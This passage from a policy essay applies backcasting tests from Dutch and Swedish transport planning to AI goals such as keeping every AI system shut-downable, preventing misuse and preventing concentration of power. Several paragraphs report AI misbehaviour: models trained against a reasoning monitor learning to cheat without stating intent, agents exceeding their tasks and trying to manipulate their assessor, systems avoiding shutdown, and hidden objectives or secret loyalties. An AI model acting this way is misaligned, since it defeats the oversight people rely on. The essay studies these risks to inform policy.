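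The shutdown must also work without the system's cooperation. Engineers have to put the controls where the system can't alter them, and test before each release whether it tries to avoid being switched off. People must also be able to manage without the system, which an engineer who thinks only about the switch could easily miss. If a hospital can no longer admit patients without its AI system, nobody will dare to turn it off, so hospitals that adopt such systems this year should keep another way of working and practise it.

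Whether other decisions are compatible with the limit depends on what its words mean. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Each of these people can switch off their own copy, but nobody can switch off every copy. Publishing is therefore compatible with the limit if "humans" means whoever runs the system, but not if it means a public authority.

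Two people who share the goal completely can still disagree about next year's decisions, because some decisions also depend on facts. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, which goes well beyond a switch for each system. Whether the limit requires this depends on whether engineers can reliably test that a system more capable than they are will stop when they tell it to. If they can, development could continue under test. If they can't, the only safe way to respect the limit is not to build such systems, and governments need some means of stopping anyone who tries.

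The limit leaves many questions open, including who holds the switch, when they should use it and who receives the profits from AI. A dictator with a reliable switch for every AI system in the country would satisfy it, and so would a terrorist whose system stops on command after helping to design a virus. By Alliance-SSD's criteria, the limit is general and fairly concrete but not sufficient, even to prevent loss of control, because people also have to notice in time that something is wrong.

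### How a vague goal shows in the plan

"AI that benefits all of humanity" has the same fault as the Brundtland definition. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR could probably all endorse it. A plan that starts from it will probably consist of steps nobody opposes, such as funding research, consulting widely and raising awareness. The planners can't name a measure the goal ruled out, or an event that would show they had failed to reach it.

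The trouble becomes serious when two measures conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets more people use it, but the model can't then be recalled if it proves dangerous, and one can defend either publishing or withholding the weights as a benefit to humanity. Whoever drafts the plan will then decide by personal preference, and readers may not notice that the goal didn't determine the choice.

One check is to replace the goal with a rival one and see whether the first year's decisions change. If they don't, the steps may serve both goals, like the couple's savings, in which case the planners can explain how each step leads to either goal. If they can't explain how it leads to even one of them, the goal is too vague. Putting a number on the goal often helps, as when the researchers on sustainable transport turned a general definition into percentage cuts in emissions.

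### Results for the three AI problems

For loss of control, the goal is clear enough if planners state it as a limit. The limit on shutdown already leads to decisions about registers, security, tests and backup systems, and people with very different hopes for AI could accept it. It needs a second limit on how quickly people must notice a fault, and a definition of who counts as "humans". Planners should also expect objections from people who would trust a system with good values even if nobody could switch it off. A goal that described in full how people and AI systems should live together would fail the test, since even whether AI systems should have rights is unsettled.

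The result for misuse is mixed. The goal that nobody uses AI to make a pandemic virus is clear, and almost everyone shares it. Planners can work back from it to the knowledge, materials and equipment an attacker would need. It is harder to set a goal for cyber attacks. They already happen, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so "no cyber attacks" is unattainable and gives planners little guidance. A threshold would be clear enough to work back from, for example that no attack cuts off a region's hospitals or electricity for more than a day, but planners would have to choose and justify it.

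Preventing concentration of power passes this test only in part. The part that is clear enough is that nobody should use AI to seize power unlawfully. Forethought, drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to capabilities that make a coup possible. Working back from these dangers leads to measures such as requiring AI systems to obey the law, limiting even senior executives' access to them, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

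When power is concentrated lawfully, though, people don't agree on how much is too much for a firm or a state. If one firm came to earn a tenth of the world's income by selling better products, Andreessen would have grounds to call it a success, while DAIR would want to redistribute the firm's power. Until there is an agreed limit, planners can work back from several visions and take the steps those visions share, or make new arrangements temporary. But they can't backcast from "a fair balance of power" and expect to learn what to do this year.

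## Second test: do present trends lead away from the goal?

Even a planner with a clear goal may not need to backcast. If the couple who want a 60,000-euro deposit already save 550 euros a month, they will have 66,000 euros in ten years and can leave things as they are. Höjer and Mattsson built this check into their version of the method in 2000. Åkerman and Höjer (2006), in *How much transport can the climate stand?*, restate it in four steps:

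1. Set one or a few long-term targets.
2. Compare each target with the current situation, prevailing trends and expected developments.
3. Develop images of the future that meet the target.
4. Analyse those images, for instance whether they are feasible and what paths lead to them.

Planners go on to the images only if the comparison in step 2 shows that they would otherwise miss the target. KTH's *Backcasting and Sustainable transport scenarios for 2050* (2015), lecture slides from the technical university in Stockholm where Höjer works, includes a flow chart that leads from forecasts to the question of whether the future meets the target, and goes on to the images only if the answer is no. Kishita and colleagues describe ordinary planning as the relevant method when people can probably reach the goal without structural change.

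The comparison therefore requires projecting present trends and then checking whether modest changes would close the gap between where they lead and the goal. The couple who save 300 euros a month will be 24,000 euros short, but a pay rise might cover that without any other change in their lives. The projection comes first because the size of the gap determines how big the changes must be.

The case for backcasting therefore rests on a forecast. Dreborg criticised forecasters for building on dominant trends, but a planner has to extend those trends to find out whether they are the problem. This is compatible with Dreborg's criticism because the planner uses the forecast as a warning rather than a plan. The forecast also doesn't have to be as accurate as the traffic estimate an engineer needs to choose between two lanes and three, because it only has to show whether the country will miss its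 target.

### The gap in Dutch transport

Geurs and van Wee based their business-as-usual projection on forecasts from the national transport models up to 2015, then extended the trends to 2030. They assumed that people would keep their travel habits and that new vehicles would meet the upcoming, stricter European emission standards. On these assumptions, car traffic would grow by 75% between 1990 and 2030, and the number of air passengers would rise to three and a half times its 1990 level.

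| Emissions (1990 = 100) | 2030 on present trends | 2030 target | Cut needed from the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 159 | 20 | 87% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 67 | 10 | 85% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 46 | 10 | 78% |
| Fine particles | 78 | 10 | 87% |

For carbon dioxide, the necessary cut is 1 − 20/159, or about 87%. This is more than the 80% in the target because emissions would have grown in the meantime.

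Geurs and van Wee also write that carbon dioxide would increase by "more than 30%", which is hard to reconcile with the 59% in their table. The higher figure is more plausible, since emissions had already risen by about 30% by 2000. But the test gives the same result either way. Starting from 130 instead of 159, the country would still have to cut emissions by 85%. Present trends would meet the target only if the projection were about eight times too high.

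The other pollutants are more useful for applying the test to AI, because their trends were heading in the right direction. Cars were getting cleaner, and nitrogen oxides would fall by a third even with far more traffic, but they would still be nearly seven times over the target in 2030. The test therefore has to consider where trends will be by the date that matters, because a planner who looks only at their direction could assume that slow progress is enough.

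Geurs and van Wee then worked out what closing the gap would take. In their scenario, about half of the cut in carbon dioxide comes from better technology and the other half from changes in how people and goods move. New cars become 80% more fuel-efficient in thirty years, although they had improved by only about 25% in the previous twenty. Each resident receives a tradable carbon budget, enough to drive about 8,000 kilometres a year in an efficient hybrid or 1,400 in a conventional car.

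Geurs and van Wee also counted back from 2030 to find when each policy had to start. Past Dutch measures to reduce emissions had taken about six years to win acceptance and another eighteen to put into practice. At that pace, a measure would have had to enter the political debate by 2006, two years after the paper came out, to work fully by 2030. They estimated that the whole package would lower national income in 2030 by about 4 to 8%, and they doubted that the country would adopt it. Åkerman and Höjer point out that people may find none of the images of the future in a backcasting study realistic, and that this may itself be an important result.

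### When a forecast helps to bring itself about

Suppose 20,000 cars a day use a road and engineers forecast 24,000 in ten years, so the council widens the road. Congestion would have held traffic on the old road to 22,000, but the extra lanes attract another 10%. The engineers count 24,200 cars and conclude that they were right, though 2,200 of those cars are there only because the council acted on the forecast.

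For decades, British planners followed the approach that Goodwin describes in *Beyond ‘Predict and Provide’*. They forecast the growth in traffic, calculated the road space it would need, built it, and expected this to solve congestion. But road improvements attract extra cars, which traffic engineers call induced traffic. Goodwin estimates that an average improvement has induced about 10% extra traffic in the short run and perhaps 20% in the long run, with a lot of variation.

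Officials knew about induced traffic long before they took it seriously. When the Great West Road opened near London in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, and traffic on the old route didn't fall. *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (Goodwin, 2026), a paper for the British Department for Transport, takes this case from a 1938 government study. In the late 1970s the ministry nevertheless decided that new roads hardly affected the amount of traffic, except in special cases such as estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for that decision. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that objectors at road inquiries could not challenge the traffic forecasts, in effect because the forecasts were government policy. The ruling, which no longer applies, came close to requiring road planners to forecast their own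 decisions, as Lovins had accused energy planners of doing.

The effect has limits, though. RAND's *A review of induced travel demand* gives a lower estimate than Goodwin's, that a 10% increase in road capacity could lead to 2% more demand on the network. The two aren't directly comparable, since Goodwin's is for an average improvement and RAND's for a given increase in capacity, but RAND's gives little reason to think that new roads simply fill up. Goodwin also reports that from 1989 to 2025 official forecasts of national traffic were systematically too high, by a growing margin, so building roads for the forecast traffic produced only some of it.

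Forecasts of AI can work in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. The chip industry turned it into a shared timetable. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Likewise, a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is near may attract money and talented researchers, and so bring it nearer.

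Rivalry between states strengthens this trend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects statements by people who want the United States to reach AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The U.S. government's AI Action Plan calls it imperative that America and its allies win the race. An official in Beijing who reads either document has good reason to spend more on AI, and an official in Washington can then point to that spending as proof that the race is real.

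Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions that they may provoke regulation, which would change the course of development. This is a problem for the forecast-first procedure. A forecaster might reasonably expect AI to go well because governments will become alarmed and act in time. A minister who reads that forecast might conclude that there is no gap to close and do nothing, which would remove the forecaster's reason for expecting AI to go well.

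To avoid the trap, planners have to ask what would happen under present policies, not what will happen all things considered. The Dutch projection included the emission standards that legislators were already working on but left out any that the study itself might inspire. A projection for AI should similarly include the laws, safety research and company rules that already exist or are clearly on the way, but leave out any treaty that the projection itself might prompt.

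### A projection for AI

Nobody can make a table for AI like the one for Dutch transport, because there is no agreed unit for how controllable AI systems are. But the test only requires a judgement on whether the world will stay within a limit, such as humans being able to shut down every AI system.

There is little dispute that AI is becoming more capable, and there are reasons to expect each improvement to help produce the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how developers have moved from having people label data by hand to training AI systems on data or with the help of other AI systems. Researchers have suggested that improvements in software, chip design and the capacity to mass-produce AI chips could then reinforce one another. The speed of this process greatly affects how long a planner has, but it has much less effect on whether the trend leads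 towards the limit or away from it.

Whether present trends lead away from the goal also depends on the safeguards, and the evidence on those is mixed. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning that another model wrote down while it worked on programming tasks. This monitor caught about 95% of the cases in which the model cheated, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers also trained the model to produce reasoning that the monitor would not flag, it learned to cheat without writing down its intent. Developers could therefore destroy a useful safeguard by training models to satisfy it, and a company in a hurry might do so without noticing.

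AI systems can also do some of the safety work. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had asked an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) to find a hidden objective that they had trained into another model. Working alone, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. That is encouraging for a young technique, but a method that fails more than half the time is not reliable enough for checking a system that nobody could withdraw after release.

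Safeguards can improve quickly while the world moves further from the goal. Suppose that AI agents carry out ten million tasks a year, and that an agent escapes the limits its operators set in one out of every ten million tasks, or about once a year. Now suppose the number of tasks grows tenfold every year, while engineers make each task five times safer every year. After three years, each task would be 125 times safer, but there would be 1,000 times as many tasks, so agents would escape about eight times a year.

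These numbers are invented, and if safety improved twentyfold a year, escapes would soon become very rare. But the example shows that a planner needs both the failure rate per task and the number of tasks. A company that reports only the failure rate leaves out half of the calculation, and so does a critic who reports only that incidents have risen since last year.

### Capability, competition or slow safeguards

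Dreborg's condition is that dominant trends are part of the problem, so applying it means identifying which trends those are. Åkerman and Höjer did this for Swedish transport. Their target was 4.6 megawatt-hours of energy per person a year, which they calculated by dividing the energy the world could safely use in 2050 equally among nine billion people and giving a third of each share to transport. In 2000, Swedes used 12.5 megawatt-hours each. Better vehicles could roughly halve the energy needed per kilometre by 2050, but forecasters also expected people and goods to travel about twice as far, so the total would barely fall. When Åkerman and Höjer combined the technology of 2050 with the traffic of 2000, they found that Sweden would nearly reach the target, so the main obstacle was the growth in traffic.

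One can do the same for AI in rough terms, by holding one trend still and letting the others run.

If capability stopped at today's level, safeguards would have time to catch up. Existing systems could still do harm, and criminals would keep finding new uses for them, but nobody would have to control a system much more capable than its makers. So growing capability is part of the loss-of-control problem.

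If competition stopped instead, and a single cautious developer carried on alone, capability would still grow. The developer could wait for better tests, which would matter a lot if *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is right that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. *Against racing to AGI* gives an example of the pressure on rules: companies such as OpenAI have opposed particular regulations, including some on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would harm America's chances against China. But waiting wouldn't solve the technical problems by itself, and a single developer of the world's most capable systems is what people who worry about concentration of power want to prevent.

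If safeguards kept pace with capability, the danger of losing control of AI would mostly disappear, however fast the companies raced, and misuse would become harder. But concentration of power might get worse, because an AI system that reliably obeys its operator will also obey an operator who wants to abolish elections.

So no single trend is to blame for all three problems. The risk of losing control comes from capability advancing faster than safeguards, and competition matters mainly because it widens that gap. Planners can agree that the present course is bad and still respond differently. One who thinks capability itself is the problem will look for ways to hold it back, while one who blames the gap will want more people working on safeguards.

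### The benefits of the same trend

A critic can reply that AI's growing capability will also cure diseases, make people richer and supply the tools to keep AI safe, so calling it "the problem" seems perverse. Dutch traffic policymakers could have said something similar about driving, which takes people to jobs, schools and friends.

The history of nitrogen oxide pollution supports the critic. The car industry that caused the pollution also developed the catalytic converter, and emissions fell while traffic grew. If AI safety turns out the same way, better models will find the faults in other models, and developers will reach the goal without changing course.

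But the converters spread because of regulation as well as better engineering. Geurs and van Wee attribute the cleaner cars to European emission standards. In the same years, the industry let carbon dioxide emissions rise by about 30%, although it could have sold smaller and lighter cars. A trend that makes a safeguard possible doesn't guarantee that anyone will install it. AI's ability to help with safety research is a good reason to expect some progress, but how much depends on what share of the best systems developers devote to it and whether they wait for the results. Devoting a large share to safety or waiting for results would slow a developer down in a race.

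The benefits do matter for how planners describe the goal. The KTH slides treat transport as a means to other things, such as seeing a doctor, so a city with shorter distances can give people the same access with less driving. Geurs and van Wee likewise assumed that people in 2030 would take part in about as many activities as before while travelling much less. Patients who want a cure for a disease don't particularly care whether the AI that helps find it can also write computer viruses or run a company. Planners can aim to keep the benefits and change the trend only if developers can separate the useful capabilities from the dangerous ones. Otherwise, the choice depends on how likely a disaster is.

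### How the result depends on the odds

People disagree about those odds by a factor of ten or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Other participants were asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. The answers evidently depend on the wording, so they can't serve as measurements of the risk.

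Small differences between such estimates can still decide whether to leave the present course. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if trends continue. Suppose that some other path would halve it, and would also cost 1% of the value of every future in which there is no catastrophe. If we count a catastrophe as worth nothing and a good future as worth 1, the other path is better when

0.99 × (1 − *p*/2) > 1 − *p*

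which is true when *p* is more than about 2%. The tournament's AI experts would therefore leave the present course and its superforecasters would stay on it, without any disagreement about values. If the other path cost only 0.1%, the threshold would drop to about 0.2%, and both groups would want to take it. People who argue about AI risk often talk only about *p*, but here the cost of the alternative matters just as much.

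The forecast-first procedure also assumes that planners can answer yes or no when asked whether the target will be met, which they can't do from a small probability of disaster alone. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction over 78 years is low enough that someone who believes it could see no need to backcast. It is also about one chance in 20,000 each year, which is almost 500 times too high if the goal is to keep the risk below one in ten million a year. Planners must say how much risk they will accept before they can say whether present trends miss the goal. Researchers on the OECD's transport project did this for air pollution when they derived a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from acceptable levels of risk to health, but there is no equivalent for AI.

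Another reason to be careful with these estimates is that most people who give a figure are predicting the actual future, in which governments and companies presumably react to warnings. The test needs the probability under present policies. A forecaster who says 3% may believe the probability would be 10% if nobody reacted, so low estimates of catastrophe don't prove that people can safely carry on as they are.

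### Which AI problems pass

Loss of control passes this test, though with less certainty than Dutch carbon dioxide did. AI capability is growing, competition gives developers a reason to hurry, and the best safeguards either fail often or are easy to spoil. But no figure shows that the world will miss the limit on shutdown by a factor of eight. Someone who expects automated safety research to overtake capability soon can reasonably disagree, but should be willing to say what success rate the auditing agents would reach within a year or two if that view is right.

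Biological misuse probably passes this test too. The goal is that nobody uses AI to make a pandemic virus, and the trend towards wider access to expert help increases the number of people who might try. Defenders also benefit, for instance through faster vaccines, but a vaccine comes after someone has already made the virus. Cyber attacks are much harder to judge. The goal is that no attack cuts off a region's hospitals for more than a day, and the same AI system can find a weakness for a hospital that wants to repair it or a gang that wants to exploit it. The trend may well lead towards the goal if hospitals install repairs quickly, but it leads away if they take months. A planner would need a forecast for each case, and an ordinary programme to speed up repairs might be enough.

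For concentration of power, the trend depends on which danger we consider. Leaders who want to seize power unlawfully have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. As AI systems take over more of that work, fewer people can refuse, so this trend leads away from the goal. The effect of competition is less clear. While several companies and states are close together in the race, none can dominate the rest, which is good. But some are racing because they believe, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports, that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both want democratic countries to get there before authoritarian ones, because they think a more democratic world depends on it. If the winner could dominate the others, the race spreads power only until someone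 wins. For lawful concentration of power, there is still no agreed limit to compare a forecast with.

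## Third test: would adjustments be enough, or must structures change?

People can often close the gap between present trends and the goal without changing anything fundamental. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues call a normative scenario preserving if people can reach the target within present social and economic structures, and transforming if those structures have to change. If a pay rise and cheaper holidays would give our couple the extra 200 euros a month, their scenario is preserving. If both already work full time and rent takes half their income, they may need a transforming one, such as leaving the city or buying a house with friends.

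Höjer's rule is to use ordinary planning for goals that people can reach without structural change. Kishita and colleagues, including Höjer, make this rule part of their definition, so a study counts as backcasting only if its goal requires structural change. By that definition, the couple who divided 60,000 euros by 120 months were doing ordinary planning. The definition also makes it impossible to find that backcasting works badly on small problems, because a study of a small problem wouldn't count as backcasting.

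The rule is more useful as advice about where to put effort. Designing a different system in detail takes a lot of work, and it isn't worth doing if a few routine measures would be enough. The opposite mistake is to spend ten years on routine measures that could never have been enough.

### Adding up the adjustments

A planner can apply the rule by listing the available adjustments, estimating what each would contribute, and checking what gap remains. For example, Geurs and van Wee projected that carbon dioxide emissions from aircraft would reach 252 by 2030, with 1990 as 100. Better engines, better designs and fuller planes could cut energy use per passenger-kilometre by 45%, which would bring emissions down to 252 × 0.55, or about 139. The target for transport as a whole was 20, so aircraft would still emit about seven times what the target would allow if it applied to them separately.

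Geurs and van Wee therefore also cut air travel by 75% compared with the projection. High-speed trains would replace most short flights, telecommunications would replace most long business trips, and people would take distant holidays less often. The cut in travel applies only to the emissions that remain after the technical improvements, which leaves 139 × 0.25, or about 35. That is still above 20, so emissions from other vehicles would have to be cut by more than their proportional share.

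The researchers also drew up a scenario that relied on technology alone, the closest the project came to a preserving scenario. People would travel much as before, but in cleaner vehicles. Geurs and van Wee thought this very unlikely to be enough, partly because it would also require large-scale clean energy in other sectors and countries. In their combined scenario, they assumed that every car in 2030 would be a hybrid with a combustion engine, because carbon-neutral fuels would cost too much. Twenty years later, battery-electric cars are common on Dutch roads. New adjustments can become available while a plan is under way, so planners should check for them every few years.

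As a rough check, a measure is an adjustment if somebody already has the authority and a reason to take it. An airline, for example, can order more efficient aircraft and has a reason to, because they save fuel. The tradable carbon budgets in the Dutch scenario would have required parliament to create a new market and a body to police it. Quist makes a related point in lecture slides for TU Delft (2007), where he lists a lack of suitable institutions among the situations in which visions of the future help.

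### Problems that span many sectors

Dreborg's condition of complexity affects how far separate adjustments can go. The trade site Sustainable Brands' *Backcasting a Roadmap to Transformational Change* describes complex problems as "affecting many sectors and levels of society", and Dutch freight was one of these. Geurs and van Wee assumed that food would travel 40% less far. They also assumed 20% fewer other goods travelling 25% less far, which cuts freight of those goods by 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. A transport minister can set speed limits and road tolls but can't make farmers grow food for their own region, or manufacturers build washing machines that last longer. Some of the changes were beyond the Dutch government's power because they required different patterns of production across Europe.

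Complex problems don't always need new structures, though. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US official, who suggests judging AI as we judge airlines, by whether they run on time and how long they have gone without a crash. Flying involves manufacturers, airlines, airports and air traffic controllers in nearly every country, yet it has become very safe through thousands of small changes, many made after accidents. But those changes were possible because investigators worked out what had caused each crash and authorities could make airlines act on the findings. AI has few such institutions so far, and if a system permanently escapes human control, people may not get the chance to learn from it.

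### The case for adjusting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for gradual policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they expect people to remain in control of it. They recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit damage from shocks nobody can predict in detail.

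For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks an AI model to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the criminal knows the rest of the plan. A developer who trains the model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. They conclude that the main defences must be outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training. All of these already exist, so improving them is an adjustment.

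"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the way organisations adopt technology guards against loss of control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts a similar system with an important decision. The paper treats deception, where a system behaves well only until it has enough power, as an engineering problem. Testers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to help detect the deception.

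This argument assumes that people will notice bad behaviour while it is still harmless. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, AI agents in an episode involving OpenAI went beyond their tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them. The damage was small and people found out, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But this happened during the kind of trial that should keep such systems away from important work, and more capable agents could do much more harm at that stage.

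Researchers who expect much faster progress reject several of the premises. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back AI progress, and that people can rely on controlling AI systems without aligning them. If these researchers are right only about speed, the adjustments may be correct but come too late. If they are right about control, better filters and monitoring would not be enough even with plenty of time.

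Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that policies which suit one view of AI can be harmful if the other is right. They recommend some measures whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they also favour open models and more competition, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue both cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice is useful only if governments decide beforehand what would make them change course.

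*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two authors, explains which policies they want to avoid. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. One of their examples is encryption software. The US government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

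But an ordinary intervention can still require structural change. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislators to fund defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, and agencies to coordinate and share warnings. They concede that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, and warn that if it doesn't improve, it may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. If a government must fix how it makes policy before it can carry out a plan, the plan depends on structural change.

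### Slowing down by agreement

In September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had set out his proposals in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which NDTV Profit summarises.

Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, with freedom to publish what they find. This is an adjustment, because a company can do it at any time, and Anthropic has committed to it. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capability. Governments might have to exempt them from competition law for this, which would change the rules of the market a little. His proposal for worldwide coordination, particularly with China, goes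 much further, because each side would need a way to detect secret violations by the other.

He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. If the developer judges that evidence itself, this is an adjustment, since little changes except its own procedures. It becomes a structural change if a public authority judges the evidence and can refuse permission, because companies then lose the final say over developing and releasing their models.

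Any company could slow down on its own, as Huamani and Chan point out, but competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stand in the way. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time.

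A pause like this is an adjustment, since the company can start again. It may still do a lot of good if the engineers use the time well. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pause if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. An extension would be evidence that the company holds itself to a standard even when doing so costs money. If it resumed training without meeting the standard, outsiders would have good reason to stop relying on voluntary pauses.

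The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary too. Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants a federal law. According to UA.News, the law would require companies to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of dangerous ones. Such a law would change the structure of the AI industry, though Congress could pass it through normal lawmaking. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. To enforce such limits, someone would have to measure how much smarter a system is and have the power to stop its developer.

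### Halting for ten years

MIRI wants an international halt to development, not just a slowdown. If it is right about the danger of superintelligence, a slower pace only postpones the disaster unless researchers solve the problem in the meantime. Better filters and outside evaluators would then leave most of the gap open, so the planner would have to look for structures that can stop development altogether.

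One proposal for such a structure came in October 2026, when more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a pause of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones, so people could keep using the AI they already have. Fithian and Holliday think this is feasible because training takes enormous infrastructure and a few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain. The plan would change what a whole industry manufactures, whereas developers could have carried out the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter without any structural change.

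Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can enforce limits of this kind. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons to some extent because bombs require enriched uranium. But the techniques for building AI are well known, and publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Fithian and Holliday would presumably answer that AI requires advanced chips, which inspectors could control in a similar way.

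Both sides have a point, because the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and researchers cut this number by two-thirds every year. After five years, about 400 chips (100,000 / 3⁵) would be enough, and after nine years, about five. Data centres already contain far more training chips than that. A halt would probably slow research on algorithms too, so the real decline might be less steep. But if the number kept falling at all, governments would eventually have to control old chips or the research itself, which is the sort of escalation Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

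### What would show that adjustments have failed

Supporters of gradual policy can always ask for another year, and supporters of a halt can treat any incident as proof that one is needed. Both could avoid this by naming in advance, for each measure, a sign that would show whether it is enough. The signs given here are examples.

| Measure | What it changes | Sign that it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
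| Better cyber defences | existing practice | hospitals still take months to repair weaknesses that attackers exploit within days |
| Outside evaluators | existing practice | a company carries on training after its evaluators object |
| A pause by one company | existing practice | the company resumes before meeting its own standard |
| White House accord | existing practice | a company breaks it without consequences |
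| Mandatory tests, with power to ban release | structure, in one country | developers move dangerous work abroad |
| Inference-only chips | structure, worldwide | someone trains a frontier model on a small number of old chips |

Cyber defenders will see such signs often, because attacks are frequent and most do limited damage. For loss of control, the clearest sign could be the disaster itself, so planners need to act on weaker signs, such as a company overruling its evaluators. They also can't calculate the remaining gap as Geurs and van Wee did for aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. So rather than multiply invented percentages, planners can go through what the goal requires and ask whether anyone can now supply each item.

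### How far adjustments go for each AI problem

Existing organisations can supply much of what is needed, including security, tests and backup systems, to meet the limit that humans must be able to shut down every AI system. But no authority has a register of the relevant data centres in every country, or the power to stop an uncooperative developer wherever it operates. One such developer is enough to breach the limit, however careful the others are. Preventing loss of control therefore probably requires structural change. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations will catch dangerous systems early can reasonably prefer ordinary planning, provided they have decided what would change their minds.

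Cyber misuse looks more like a case for ordinary planning. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Developers and security experts responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported weaknesses, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. If the goal is that no attack cuts off a region's hospitals for more than a day, similar work may well be enough, as long as someone pays for it in hospitals that can't afford it.

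Biological misuse is a harder case because the goal is to prevent every successful attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they recommend screening orders for synthetic biology. But if 95 out of 100 suppliers screen their orders, a determined attacker will look for the other five. Getting the last suppliers to comply may require a rule that binds them in every country. That would be a structural change, though a much narrower one than controlling who may develop AI.

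Preventing concentration of power could partly mean keeping an existing structure, the soldiers and officials who can refuse to help with a coup. Governments could preserve this check by keeping enough people in the posts where refusal matters, even if AI could do the work more cheaply. If they automate those posts, they will need a new check, such as AI systems that refuse unlawful orders and independent inspectors who can confirm that they do.

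Structural measures against loss of control can make this problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that defending against superintelligence means putting AI under central control. An authority that could stop every developer would also be very useful to a leader trying to stay in power. Planners who work on only one of the two problems could easily miss this conflict.

Competition authorities can already block mergers and sometimes break up firms, so there are adjustments to try for lawful concentration. But without an agreed limit on concentration, nobody can work out how far those adjustments would fall short.

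## Fourth test: do those who cause the harm escape its cost?

Suppose ten households share a heating bill equally. If our couple leave a window open all winter and waste 100 euros' worth of heat, they pay 10 euros of it and their neighbours pay the rest. The neighbours have the same reason to be careless. A forecaster who predicts the building's consumption next year from past years will probably be right, but only because everyone will keep using heat as if it cost a tenth of its price.

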